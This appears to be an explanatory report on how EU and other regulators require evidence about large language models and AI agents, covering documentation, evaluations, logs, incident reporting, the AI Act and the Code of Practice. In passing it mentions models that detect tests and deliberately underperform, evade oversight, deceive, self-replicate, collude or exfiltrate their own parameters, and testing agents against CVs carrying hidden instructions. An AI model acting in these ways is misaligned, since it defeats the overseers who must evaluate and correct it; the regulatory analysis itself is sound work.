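# Regulation of Large Language Models and AI Agents: What Evidence Firms Must Produce and How It Is Enforced

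## What a regulator can ask a firm to show about an AI system

Governments in Europe, North America and Asia have begun to regulate large language models and AI agents, and most of their rules require the firms that build or use these systems to produce evidence of how the systems behave. The firms hold most of the relevant knowledge. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, points out that developers know which data they used, which safety problems came up during development and how a model did on internal tests. Much of this never leaves the company. Governments require evidence to narrow the gap between what firms know and what outsiders know.

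### From a language model to a refund agent

A large language model is a computer program that developers train on large amounts of text until it can write, translate, summarise and answer questions. By itself it only takes in text and produces text, so a shop that wants to automate its refunds needs more than the model.

Suppose a software firm builds a refund agent for online shops. It pays to use a large AI developer's model instead of training its own, and writes a scaffold, the software that gives the model instructions, a memory and tools. These tools search the shop's returns policy, look up orders in its database and connect to the payment service. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the scaffold passes the message to the model. The model outputs a request for the order, and the scaffold looks it up and feeds the result back. This loop continues until the model outputs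 an instruction to refund £40 or to hand the case to a member of staff.

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions through tools with little human involvement in each step. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly defines an agent system in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools. Its questions cover only agents whose actions, such as making a payment, cause lasting changes outside the system.

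The model is the trained network, and the system is the finished product built around it. In the £40 example, the AI developer is what EU law calls the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the system, and the shop is the deployer, because it uses the system in its own work. A shop that built the agent for itself would be both provider and deployer. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent built on another firm's model creates two regulated objects, and that different companies may be responsible for them.

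EU law does not define "AI agent". In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of official answers, the European Commission reasons that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) and will also count as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

### The kinds of evidence

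*Technical documentation* is a firm's written account of how it made a model or system, covering the training data, design choices, intended uses and known limits. Developers often publish a short version as a "model card" or "system card". For the refund agent, the file would list the tools, the largest payment the agent can make alone and the version of the model inside it. An official can use the file to check whether the firm considered a given hazard and what it claimed on a given date. The file is weaker evidence of how the system behaves, because even with a complete description of the design, researchers often cannot trace why a language model turns a particular input into a particular output.

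*Evaluation results*, which come from structured tests of what a model or agent can do or tends to do, come closer. The software firm might run its agent on a thousand invented complaints, some of them fraudulent, and count the wrong payments. The result holds for the conditions of the test, and some models now behave differently when they detect a test. A firm can also combine its tests and documentation into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in a particular setting.

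A *published safety framework* is a policy statement in which a developer names the severe harms it watches for, the level of model ability at which it will act, and the measures it will then take. A typical commitment is to tighten security and monitor use in real time if a model can meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The framework gives the public a standard to hold the firm to, but it is harder to establish whether the firm meets it. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of compliance and no standardised external audits. Most frameworks also cover only catastrophic risks, so they offer little to a regulator concerned with harms such as wrongly refused refunds.

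*Logs* record each message, tool call and result in an agent's work. After a wrong payment, they are probably the best evidence available, because an investigator can trace the error to the step where it occurred. But they exist only if someone built the system to keep them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public information and correspondence with developers. Ten offered detailed traces of their actions, while twelve offered no usage monitoring or only a notice that the user had reached a limit. Even a full log leaves the cause of a decision uncertain, because the reasoning some models write as they work is not always a reliable account of how they reached the output.

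*Incident reports* tell an authority that a system has caused harm, or nearly did. They can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, and a regulator that receives many of them can spot patterns across firms. They are a poor measure of how common a harm is, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

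*An outside assessor's report* adds a judgement from someone other than the firm. Its value depends on what the assessor could see, how independent the assessor was and who may read the findings. HubSpot, which sells a platform on which businesses build their own agents, had an outside party test its product's security, but Staufer and colleagues could not find the method or the results. For 23 of the 30 agents they reviewed, they found no information about third-party testing.

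*Direct access* depends least on the firm's own account. The regulator, or experts it appoints, can test the model, read the code or inspect the premises. This takes engineers and computing power that public bodies struggle to obtain. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) compares the EU's supervisors with METR, an evaluation organisation that employs 30 people and works almost entirely on the risks of autonomous action by advanced models. With limited resources, officials need a reason to look at one firm rather than another, and it often comes from a whistleblower, a customer's complaint, or a company that bought the model and suspects a breach.

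In the refund example, the evidence would arise at different times and lie in different hands:

| Evidence | When it arises | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Before release, with later updates | AI developer for the model, software firm for the agent |
| Evaluation results | Mostly before release | Whichever firm ran the test |
| Safety framework | Before release, with later updates | AI developer |
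| Logs | During use | Software firm and shop, with fragments at the AI developer and the payment service |
| Incident report | After a harm or near miss | The firm that reports it, and the authority |
| Outside assessor's report | Before or after release | The assessor and the firm under review |
| Findings from direct access | Before or after release | The regulator |

### What the duty attaches to

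What a regulator can do with evidence depends on when the evidence is produced. Test results from before release can justify holding a product back. Logs and incident reports concern real customers and real money, but some of the harm may already have happened by the time a regulator receives them. Gardhouse and colleagues find that EU law relies largely on reporting before a product reaches the market. Authorities may therefore hold information that was accurate when filed but misses the most consequential effects of an agent in use.

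A law must also specify whether a firm is responsible for the model or the finished system. EU law imposes duties at both levels. Duties on the model have wider reach because one fix can benefit every product built on it. If the developer stops its model from reproducing sensitive training data, for example, hundreds of software firms do not each have to attempt the same repair.

Evidence about a model may not hold for a product built on it. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that were further trained to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed similar to those of more reliable models. A software firm that tuned its refund agent to sound friendly could cause the same decline, even though the AI developer's documentation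 of the original model would still be accurate. Published evidence about whole agents is scarce, and only four of the 30 agents in the index had a system card for the agent itself. It is also unsettled what a model developer should give the firms that build on its model, and NIST asked the industry about this in January 2026.

A duty to test requires a firm to run an evaluation even if it expects a bad result, while a bare duty to disclose only requires it to reveal the tests it ran. A firm that ran none can comply with the second duty by saying so. It is hard for outsiders to tell an untested product from one whose maker keeps the results private, so Staufer and colleagues wrote "none" only where they could confirm that something did not exist, and "none found" where they saw no public information. Developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results. Nine agents had published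 capability scores, often without any safety results beside them. A disclosure rule would make hidden results public, but the firm would still choose what to test.

### Why agents strain these categories

These forms of evidence suit a product that does not change after the firm describes it and that does one checkable thing at a time. An agent can be very different, as an experiment recounted by Gardhouse and colleagues shows. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had Claude run a small vending machine in its office. The agent found products that the staff wanted and adjusted its stock, but it lost money over the month because it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. The failure came from the whole series of decisions, so a test of single answers could easily have missed it. Results in Anthropic's offices became much better with improved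 models and a second agent as supervisor. But those results were a poor guide to how the same system would perform in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

Tools are a further difficulty because the risk depends heavily on an agent's permissions, which the software firm or the shop may set long after the AI developer finished its tests. A refund agent that can only read the order database can misinform a customer, but the same model connected to the payment service can empty an account. The companies that supply the tools are also mostly outside the legal scheme. Gardhouse and colleagues note that under EU law these companies are providers of neither the model nor the system, so what they must share depends largely on their contracts.

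Responsibility is spread in the same way. Almost all the agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent made on a business platform as a joint product of the platform and its customer, neither of which fully controls or sees what the other contributes. Suppose the refund agent pays the same fraudster forty times. The AI developer has records of the model's outputs, the software firm knows the instructions and tools, the shop knows the customer, and the payment service has the transactions. An investigator may need information from all four to find the cause. If a firm has to report an incident only once it can establish a causal link to its own product, each of the four may have grounds to think the duty falls on somebody else.

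The agent also changes after release. The AI developer replaces the model with a newer version, the software firm adds a tool, the shop rewrites its returns policy, and the agent's memory fills with past cases. Each change may be small, but the agent's behaviour can gradually shift as a result. Nannini and colleagues call this behavioural drift and treat it as a separate compliance problem, because somebody has to decide when the agent differs so much from the one described in the firm's file that the firm must assess it again. That point is usually clear with a conventional product, because the maker releases a new version, but an agent may reach it without anyone having decided to change anything.

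### From voluntary commitments to law

Until 2025, developers of the most advanced models produced most of this evidence voluntarily. At the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, four large developers agreed to let their models be tested before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI safety institute the promised access.

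At the next summit, in Seoul, sixteen developers from several countries made a broader pledge to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models and to manage risks throughout development and deployment. The UK government published the pledge as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024, and more companies had joined by February 2025. The British technology ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when asked when it would push for mandatory commitments.

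The pledges had some effect, with twelve companies publishing or updating a framework in 2025. But signing did not guarantee that companies would follow through. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that fulfilment varied by measure.

The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and a Code of Practice followed in 2025 to help model developers comply with it. California and New York passed statutes on the developers of frontier models, and South Korea adopted a general AI law. Binding duties began to apply in stages over 2025 and 2026, and authorities could now demand practices that had started as company policy, such as safety frameworks and incident reports. The capacity to check them has grown more slowly. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference judged most of the 24 countries it assessed to be relatively well prepared in institutions and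 organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability.

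## EU duties on model developers: evaluations, reports and the Code of Practice

Articles 51 to 55 of the EU's AI Act set out what the developer of a large language model must record, test and report. In the refund example, they apply to the AI developer because they cover the model, while another part of the Act covers the finished agent. Developers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but for models already on the market before that date, they have until 2 August 2027.

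### Which models the rules cover

Under Article 3, a general-purpose AI model is one that shows "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and can form part of many different systems. Because generality is hard to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video, and if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, typically takes about that much to train.

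The rule of thumb has exceptions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took ten times as much computation. The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

A model enters the stricter systemic-risk class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this when training used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the general-purpose figure. The European Commission's *Article 51* page still gave that threshold in the text as amended to July 2026. The Commission can also decide to add a model to the class. Its criteria include the number of users, scalability and access to tools, according to the Commission's official answers.

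The power to designate matters because training computation is only a rough measure of what a model can do, and it doesn't reflect tools connected to the model later. Developers can also leave out some computation that contributes to a model's abilities. For example, a developer that trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation, need not count the computation used to train the large one. The small model may inherit much of the large one's ability yet stay under the threshold, and the Commission would then have to rely on evidence of what the small model can do.

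A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate how much they will use before the main training run begins. They can argue that their model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but they carry the burden of proof, and their duties continue while the Commission decides. Arguing that safeguards remove the risk will not succeed, because the Commission regards a safeguard as a way to manage a risk that still exists.

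A firm that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission generally presumes that a firm has become a provider when its modification uses more than one-third of the computation used to train the original model. Few firms that adapt a large model use nearly that much. The software firm that tunes its refund agent to sound friendly would probably not have to produce its own model documentation, even if the tuning made the model less reliable.

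### What every provider must document

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists two sets of documents that every provider must keep. The first is a technical file for the authorities, which describes how the provider trained and tested the model and gives the results of its evaluations. Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents. The provider must keep this file up to date but has to hand it over only when the AI Office or a national authority asks for it.

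Developers must give information about the model to companies that want to build it into their own products, and Annex XII sets the minimum contents. The information must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do and enable them to meet their own legal duties. The developer may still protect its trade secrets. The maker of the refund agent therefore has a legal right to learn about the model's limitations before connecting it to a payment service. The developer cannot foresee every tool that others will connect to the model, so Gardhouse and colleagues argue that risk management has to continue after deployment.

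Providers must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there before it releases a model. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the two sets of documents, unless they are in the systemic-risk class. A developer generally loses this exemption if it charges for access or collects users' personal data in return.

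The second section of Annex XI lists further documentation required for systemic-risk models. For these items, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* refers developers to the Code's safety chapter. Developers who follow the safety chapter keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years. They also describe, as far as they know, how the model fits into AI systems.

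The Commission counts everything a developer does to a model after the main training run starts as work on the same model. A developer that trains its model further and releases the result as an update therefore has to revise the existing file. This suits agents reasonably well, because the developer has to keep its evidence current even if it doesn't announce a new product.

### The extra duties on systemic-risk models

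Article 55, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, adds four duties:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including their sources
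- track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The article does not specify a test or a pass mark. The details are in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter is for providers of systemic-risk models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called this chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects these developers to test and secure their models.

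The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act until harmonised standards exist. These are European technical standards that should eventually replace the Code. In the meantime, the Commission will concentrate on checking whether developers that signed the Code follow it. Under the Commission's guidelines, only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity with the Act, although Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the Code also gives one.

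### From the framework to the Model Report

The chapter, available in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, first requires a framework like those that developers pledged at Seoul, which sets out levels of risk and the safeguards for each. The developer must also estimate when its models will pass the highest risk level they have reached so far. It must finalise the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. At least once a year, it must review whether the framework is still adequate and record any failures to follow it.

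The framework also names who is responsible for risk inside the company. For example, the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026), a legal analysis, argues that this allocation of responsibilities needs more clarification than the chapter's related rules on resources and risk culture. The analysis includes a checklist for developers.

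The developer then *identifies the risks* of the particular model. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each risk could come about.

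In risk *analysis*, the developer uses model evaluations and other evidence, such as past incidents and expert interviews, to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each risk. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".

The developer then compares the model with *risk tiers*, which are levels of risk that the developer defines by what a model can do. For cyberattacks, one tier might be a model that speeds up the work of a skilled hacker, and a higher tier might be a model that can break into a well-defended network alone. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the current model has reached. The developer adds a safety margin because its tests may have missed some of the model's abilities and users may get around its safeguards.

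The developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The same rule covers further development and use, so it applies even if the developer decides not to sell the model.

The developer must give the AI Office a *Model Report*, the most important evidence in this system, by the time it releases the model. In the report, the developer justifies its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and states the conditions under which that conclusion would no longer hold. The report includes all evaluation results that bear on the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples let officials see what the model did instead of relying on a score. The report also covers the instructions the model runs under, any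 available reports by outside evaluators, and the developer's plans for the model over the next six months.

The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model goes on sale. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full version up to 15 business days late if it sends a shorter interim report without delay. Developers publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

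*Updates* are due when something seriously weakens the developer's justification for release. New tools, more computing power at the time of use, and new kinds of product built on the model can all do this. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers receive the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one is less than a month away. These duties are stronger than a single check before release, but they work best for changes that the developer makes or knows about, and it will seldom learn of a tool that the software firm adds to its refund agent.

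### What an evaluation has to show

The Code sets standards for the quality of evaluations but largely leaves the choice of test to the developer. For example, a developer that wants to know whether its model could break into a company's network might build an imitation network, give the model hacking tools and count how often the model gets in.

The result needs *internal validity*, meaning it is accurate under the test conditions. The developer should run enough attempts to rule out luck and make sure the solutions were not in the model's training data. The result also needs *external validity*, meaning it is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. If the imitation network had no security staff watching it, the developer should record that difference. *Reproducibility* means other researchers can get consistent results from the same data and conditions.

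*Elicitation*, the effort to bring out everything a model can do, often has a large effect on test results. A model might fail with a plain prompt but succeed with more time and better software around it (a scaffold). Testers must therefore put in at least as much effort as the attackers in the developer's own scenarios would. They must also match how customers will probably use the model, including the scaffold and tools, so a set of written questions would not be enough for a model that customers will run as an agent. Testers must also reduce the chance that the model detects the test and deliberately underperforms.

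The Code also sets standards for evaluators and their resources. Evaluators should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, for example through a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field. They need access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, since a model that refuses to answer may look less capable than it is. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations and requires enough computing power for long runs and repeats. Qualified outside evaluators must also take part, with some exceptions.

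These requirements address several common ways a test can make a model look safer than it is. They apply to the full assessment before release and to major updates. Between those points, developers can use lighter checks, such as automated tests, that don't have to meet the same standard.

### Where agents come in

The chapter covers models, not systems, but developers must consider the systems that others will foreseeably build the model into. An appendix lists possible sources of systemic risk, many of which describe agents. The capabilities it lists include working autonomously, planning over long periods, using tools or a computer, evading human oversight, and copying or improving itself. The tendencies include resisting changes to its goals, colluding with other AI systems, and conflicting or coordinating poorly with them. Developers must also consider the conditions in which the model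 is used, such as which tools it can access and how closely people supervise it.

The duty is stronger for some items on this list than for others. Loss of control is one of the four compulsory risks, so every developer must analyse it and set tiers for it. The Code defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and names deception and self-replication among the possible causes. The Code includes collusion between agents only as a possible source of risk. Developers must take it into account, but how thoroughly they test for it depends on the scenarios they have written.

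Gardhouse and colleagues read the requirement for open-ended testing as covering how a model behaves as part of an agent, taking a series of actions towards a goal. Under this reading, a developer that tests only single answers would have trouble defending its method. A developer could still choose a test scaffold that differs a good deal from the ones its customers build.

After release, a developer that sells its own agent must monitor the model inside that product. For agents that other firms build, the developer relies more on user feedback, incident reports and public sources. Like the voluntary frameworks, a Model Report may have little relevance to everyday harms such as wrongly refused refunds, because these will seldom count as systemic risks.

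### Deadlines for serious incidents

Signatories must send the AI Office an initial report within a fixed number of days after they learn that their model was involved in a serious incident:

| What the incident led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters or their removal by the model itself | 5 days |
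| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The initial report covers the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the developer's response. Until the incident is resolved, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution and must analyse the root cause, including the model outputs that contributed and any safeguards that failed. The developer keeps its records for at least five years.

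A developer has to report if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the harm, even indirectly. This partly solves the problem of the four firms behind a refund agent, each of which might wait for proof that it was at fault. But the reporting period starts only when the developer learns of its model's involvement, and the shop may find out weeks earlier. Signatories therefore have to tell downstream firms and users how to report incidents, although those firms and users may still not do so.

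The European Commission's guidelines refer to cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure. This wording plainly covers theft of the model, but it is less clear that the five-day rule would apply if an agent attacked someone else's computers. The resulting damage could still trigger one of the other deadlines.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Shortly before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, OpenAI set out how its safety work matched the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

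xAI signed only the Code's Safety and Security chapter, so it must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta refused to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list of signatories, though this alone does not show that they refused.

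A company that does not sign the Code must still meet the duties in Articles 53 and 55 that apply to its models. It must tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing those measures with the Code's, which in practice makes the Code a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work. If a signatory is fined, the Commission may reduce the fine because of Code commitments the signatory has carried out.

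Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission page, describes technical discussions with developers as the preferred first step, with formal powers reserved for cases where these are not enough.

### Who chooses the thresholds

A developer that follows the Code writes its own risk tiers, chooses most of the tests and decides whether the results are acceptable. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that such wide discretion could weaken the limits on agents. Two developers with equally capable models could reach opposite decisions about release while both following their own frameworks. A developer under commercial pressure also has a reason to set its next tier just above what its new model can do. The rule that one tier must remain unreached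 does not prevent this, because the developer can always add a higher one.

Officials can challenge developers' choices to some extent. Developers must address the four compulsory risks and justify their tiers to the AI Office. The office receives unredacted reports from all signatories with systemic-risk models, so it can compare them and question a developer whose tiers look unusually lenient. Outsiders cannot make the same comparison from published summaries. The requirement to use the "state of the art" also helps less where the science is young, because if nobody yet has a good test for something, such as collusion between agents, a poor one may satisfy the standard.

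The main argument for this flexibility is that fixed tests would soon be out of date. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, the experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter recommend a regular review, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. In July 2025 they named OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. A test that was hard for those models could easily become too simple before the first review. Developers could also train their models to pass a fixed test without making them safer.

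The Act's threshold gives some support to this argument. The chairs wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it or find a better measure.

New models can make tests obsolete, which is a good reason to let developers choose their tests. It is a weaker reason to let them choose their thresholds, because how much help with a biological weapon is too much depends on how much harm society will accept, and a new model does not change that. The AI Office could publish minimum tiers for the four compulsory risks and let developers choose the best current way to measure whether a model has reached them. The chairs asked the office to issue continuing guidance alongside the Code, and that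 guidance could include minimum tiers.

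## EU rules for high-risk systems and when they cover an agent

A firm that turns a bought model into a working agent falls under a separate part of the AI Act, whose strictest rules apply only to high-risk systems. A recruitment agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, so from December 2027 its provider will need a technical file, test results and logs to sell it in the EU. The refund agent is not high-risk, even though it can pay out money by itself.

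### How intended purpose decides the class

Article 6 of the Act makes an AI system high-risk in two situations. The first is when the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under existing EU law, as many medical devices do. The second, which matters more for agents built on language models, is when the provider intends the system for a use listed in Annex III. The annex covers only certain uses within eight areas, including employment, education, essential services such as credit, and law enforcement.

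The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply this test. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising, sales material and technical file. How independently the system acts does not affect its classification. A simple program that scores CVs is high-risk, while an agent that issues refunds without supervision is not, because customer service is not on the list. Nannini and colleagues classify customer-service agents the same way, unless they feed into credit or insurance decisions. The refund agent's provider still has transparency duties, such as making sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system.

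Having a person approve each decision does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. The Commission reasons that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and that this oversight does not change what a system is for.

The list makes classification fairly predictable, but it leaves out agents that can do serious damage in other areas. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses under certain conditions. Until it adds a use, providers of agents for that use do not have to produce any of the evidence required by Articles 9 to 15.

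### What follows for a general-purpose agent

Many agents have no single purpose. A provider may sell an agent that can browse the web, read files and send email, and leave customers to decide what to do with it. Under the European Commission's draft, such an agent is high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes them. This is so even if the provider names no high-risk use. It applies particularly where the agent is capable of such uses and customers will foreseeably try them.

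Banning a high-risk use in the terms of service does not keep an agent out of the high-risk category if the developer's marketing promotes that use. For example, if the terms prohibit recruitment but a demonstration video shows the agent sorting CVs, the agent would probably still be a high-risk system.

Most developers of general-purpose agents will presumably exclude high-risk uses, because they would otherwise have to prepare tests and files for hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and every other listed use. This shifts the burden to customers. An employer that still uses such an agent to rank applicants changes its intended purpose, and under Article 25 the employer can become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider would normally have to help with documents and technical access. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amendments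 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removes this duty if the original provider clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. The employer would then need a technical file for an agent whose design it cannot see. In practice it could not lawfully use the agent for hiring, though an authority could enforce this only if it discovered the use.

A developer could challenge the Commission's reading, because the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and the developer could argue it has specified nothing about recruitment. The Commission's best answer is that providers of the most capable agents would otherwise avoid the rules by marketing them vaguely. The final text, like the Commission's guidelines on models, will not be binding, so the Court of Justice may have to decide. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission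 said it would adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company.

### A recruitment agent that ranks and writes to candidates

Suppose a software firm builds a recruitment agent on a bought model and sells it to employers. The agent reads applications, ranks the candidates against the job description, writes to them and books interviews.

Annex III lists systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so ranking candidates makes this agent high-risk. One of the European Commission's examples is a tool that gives recruiters a list of the top five candidates. Recruiters can override the list, but the tool is still high-risk because they rely on the ranking as a primary input.

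The agent's other functions might escape the rules if the firm sold them separately. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it only does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result
- prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make.

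The Commission considers a tool exempt if it only schedules interviews or acknowledges applications, or if it checks whether a lawyer is on the professional register. A system that profiles people, such as an agent that ranks candidates by suitability, cannot be exempt. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things like a person's likely performance at work.

The firm could try to divide the agent into separate modules for extracting skills, scoring candidates and writing the emails. The Commission's draft would treat the combination as a single system, and it expressly applies this approach to "agentic AI systems". The draft is inconsistent about how broadly the approach applies. One paragraph covers linked components only if together they serve a high-risk purpose, while another could deny the exemption to any part of an agentic system. The narrower reading makes more sense because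 the draft also allows exemptions for functions that are genuinely separate.

Small design choices can change whether a system is high-risk. A tool that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's list of required skills is exempt, but it becomes high-risk if it chooses the required skills itself. An agent that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker is outside the rules altogether, because the jobseeker controls it and the employer never sees the ranking.

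### The file, the tests and the logs

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for a high-risk system, and Annex IV lists the contents of its technical file. The right-hand column gives examples of how the software firm could meet these requirements.

| Provision | What the provider must have | Example for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9: risk management | A record of risks and safeguards, updated throughout the system's life, and tests against measures and thresholds set in advance | A limit on the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates, with test results |
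| Article 10: data | Records of where the data came from, how staff prepared it, and what checks for bias and gaps found | A description of the CVs behind the ranking, noting groups with few examples |
| Article 11 and Annex IV: technical documentation | A complete file before sale, with later updates | Model version, instructions, tools, permissions, and signed and dated test reports |
| Article 12: record-keeping | Automatic logging of relevant events throughout the system's life | Each application read, score given, tool called and email sent |
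| Article 13: information for deployers | Instructions that state the purpose, accuracy, known limits and how to use the logs | A warning that rankings are less reliable for CVs in certain languages |
| Article 14: human oversight | Controls that let people understand, override and stop the system | A hold on rejection emails until a recruiter releases them |
| Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Evidence of suitable and consistent performance and of resistance to errors and attacks | Tests with CVs that contain hidden instructions to the model |

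In the *technical file*, the provider must also explain the main design choices, how it used components from other companies, and why its performance measures suit the product. The file must include a plan for monitoring the agent after sale and describe any future changes that the provider has already assessed. The provider must keep the file for ten years. Small and medium-sized firms, and the slightly larger companies that EU law calls small mid-caps, can use a simplified form.

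The *data* requirements are awkward for a firm that did not train its own model. It can document the applications it used for tuning and testing, but it will rarely see the text on which the AI developer trained the model. Article 25 partly addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models, tools and services to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Tool suppliers are therefore less free to withhold information when the agent is high-risk, although the duty does not cover free and open-source tools.

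To test for discrimination, the firm may need sensitive data such as applicants' ethnicity or disabilities. A new Article 4a allows it to use such data under strict conditions. The firm must show that other data, including artificial data, would not work, and delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

Logs must help people recognise when the system becomes risky or has changed substantially. The provider and the employer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. A rejected candidate may complain within that time, but an investigator who suspects a slow change over two years could find the early records gone.

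*Human oversight* is difficult when an agent handles far more cases than a person can read. A recruiter with 2,000 applications may look closely at only the top ten and miss a strong candidate the agent ranked 900th. A useful control would also show the recruiter a random sample of low-ranked applications. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people. Nannini and colleagues warn that an agent could also learn to evade oversight through reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful results.

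### Whether accuracy and robustness measure an agent's performance

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these concepts are poor proxies for whether an agent does its job. They think robustness comes closest but is hard to achieve.

Anthropic's vending-machine experiment supports their view. The agent offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff told the agent it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the agent did not recognise the limits of what it could do, and an accuracy score would reveal little about that.

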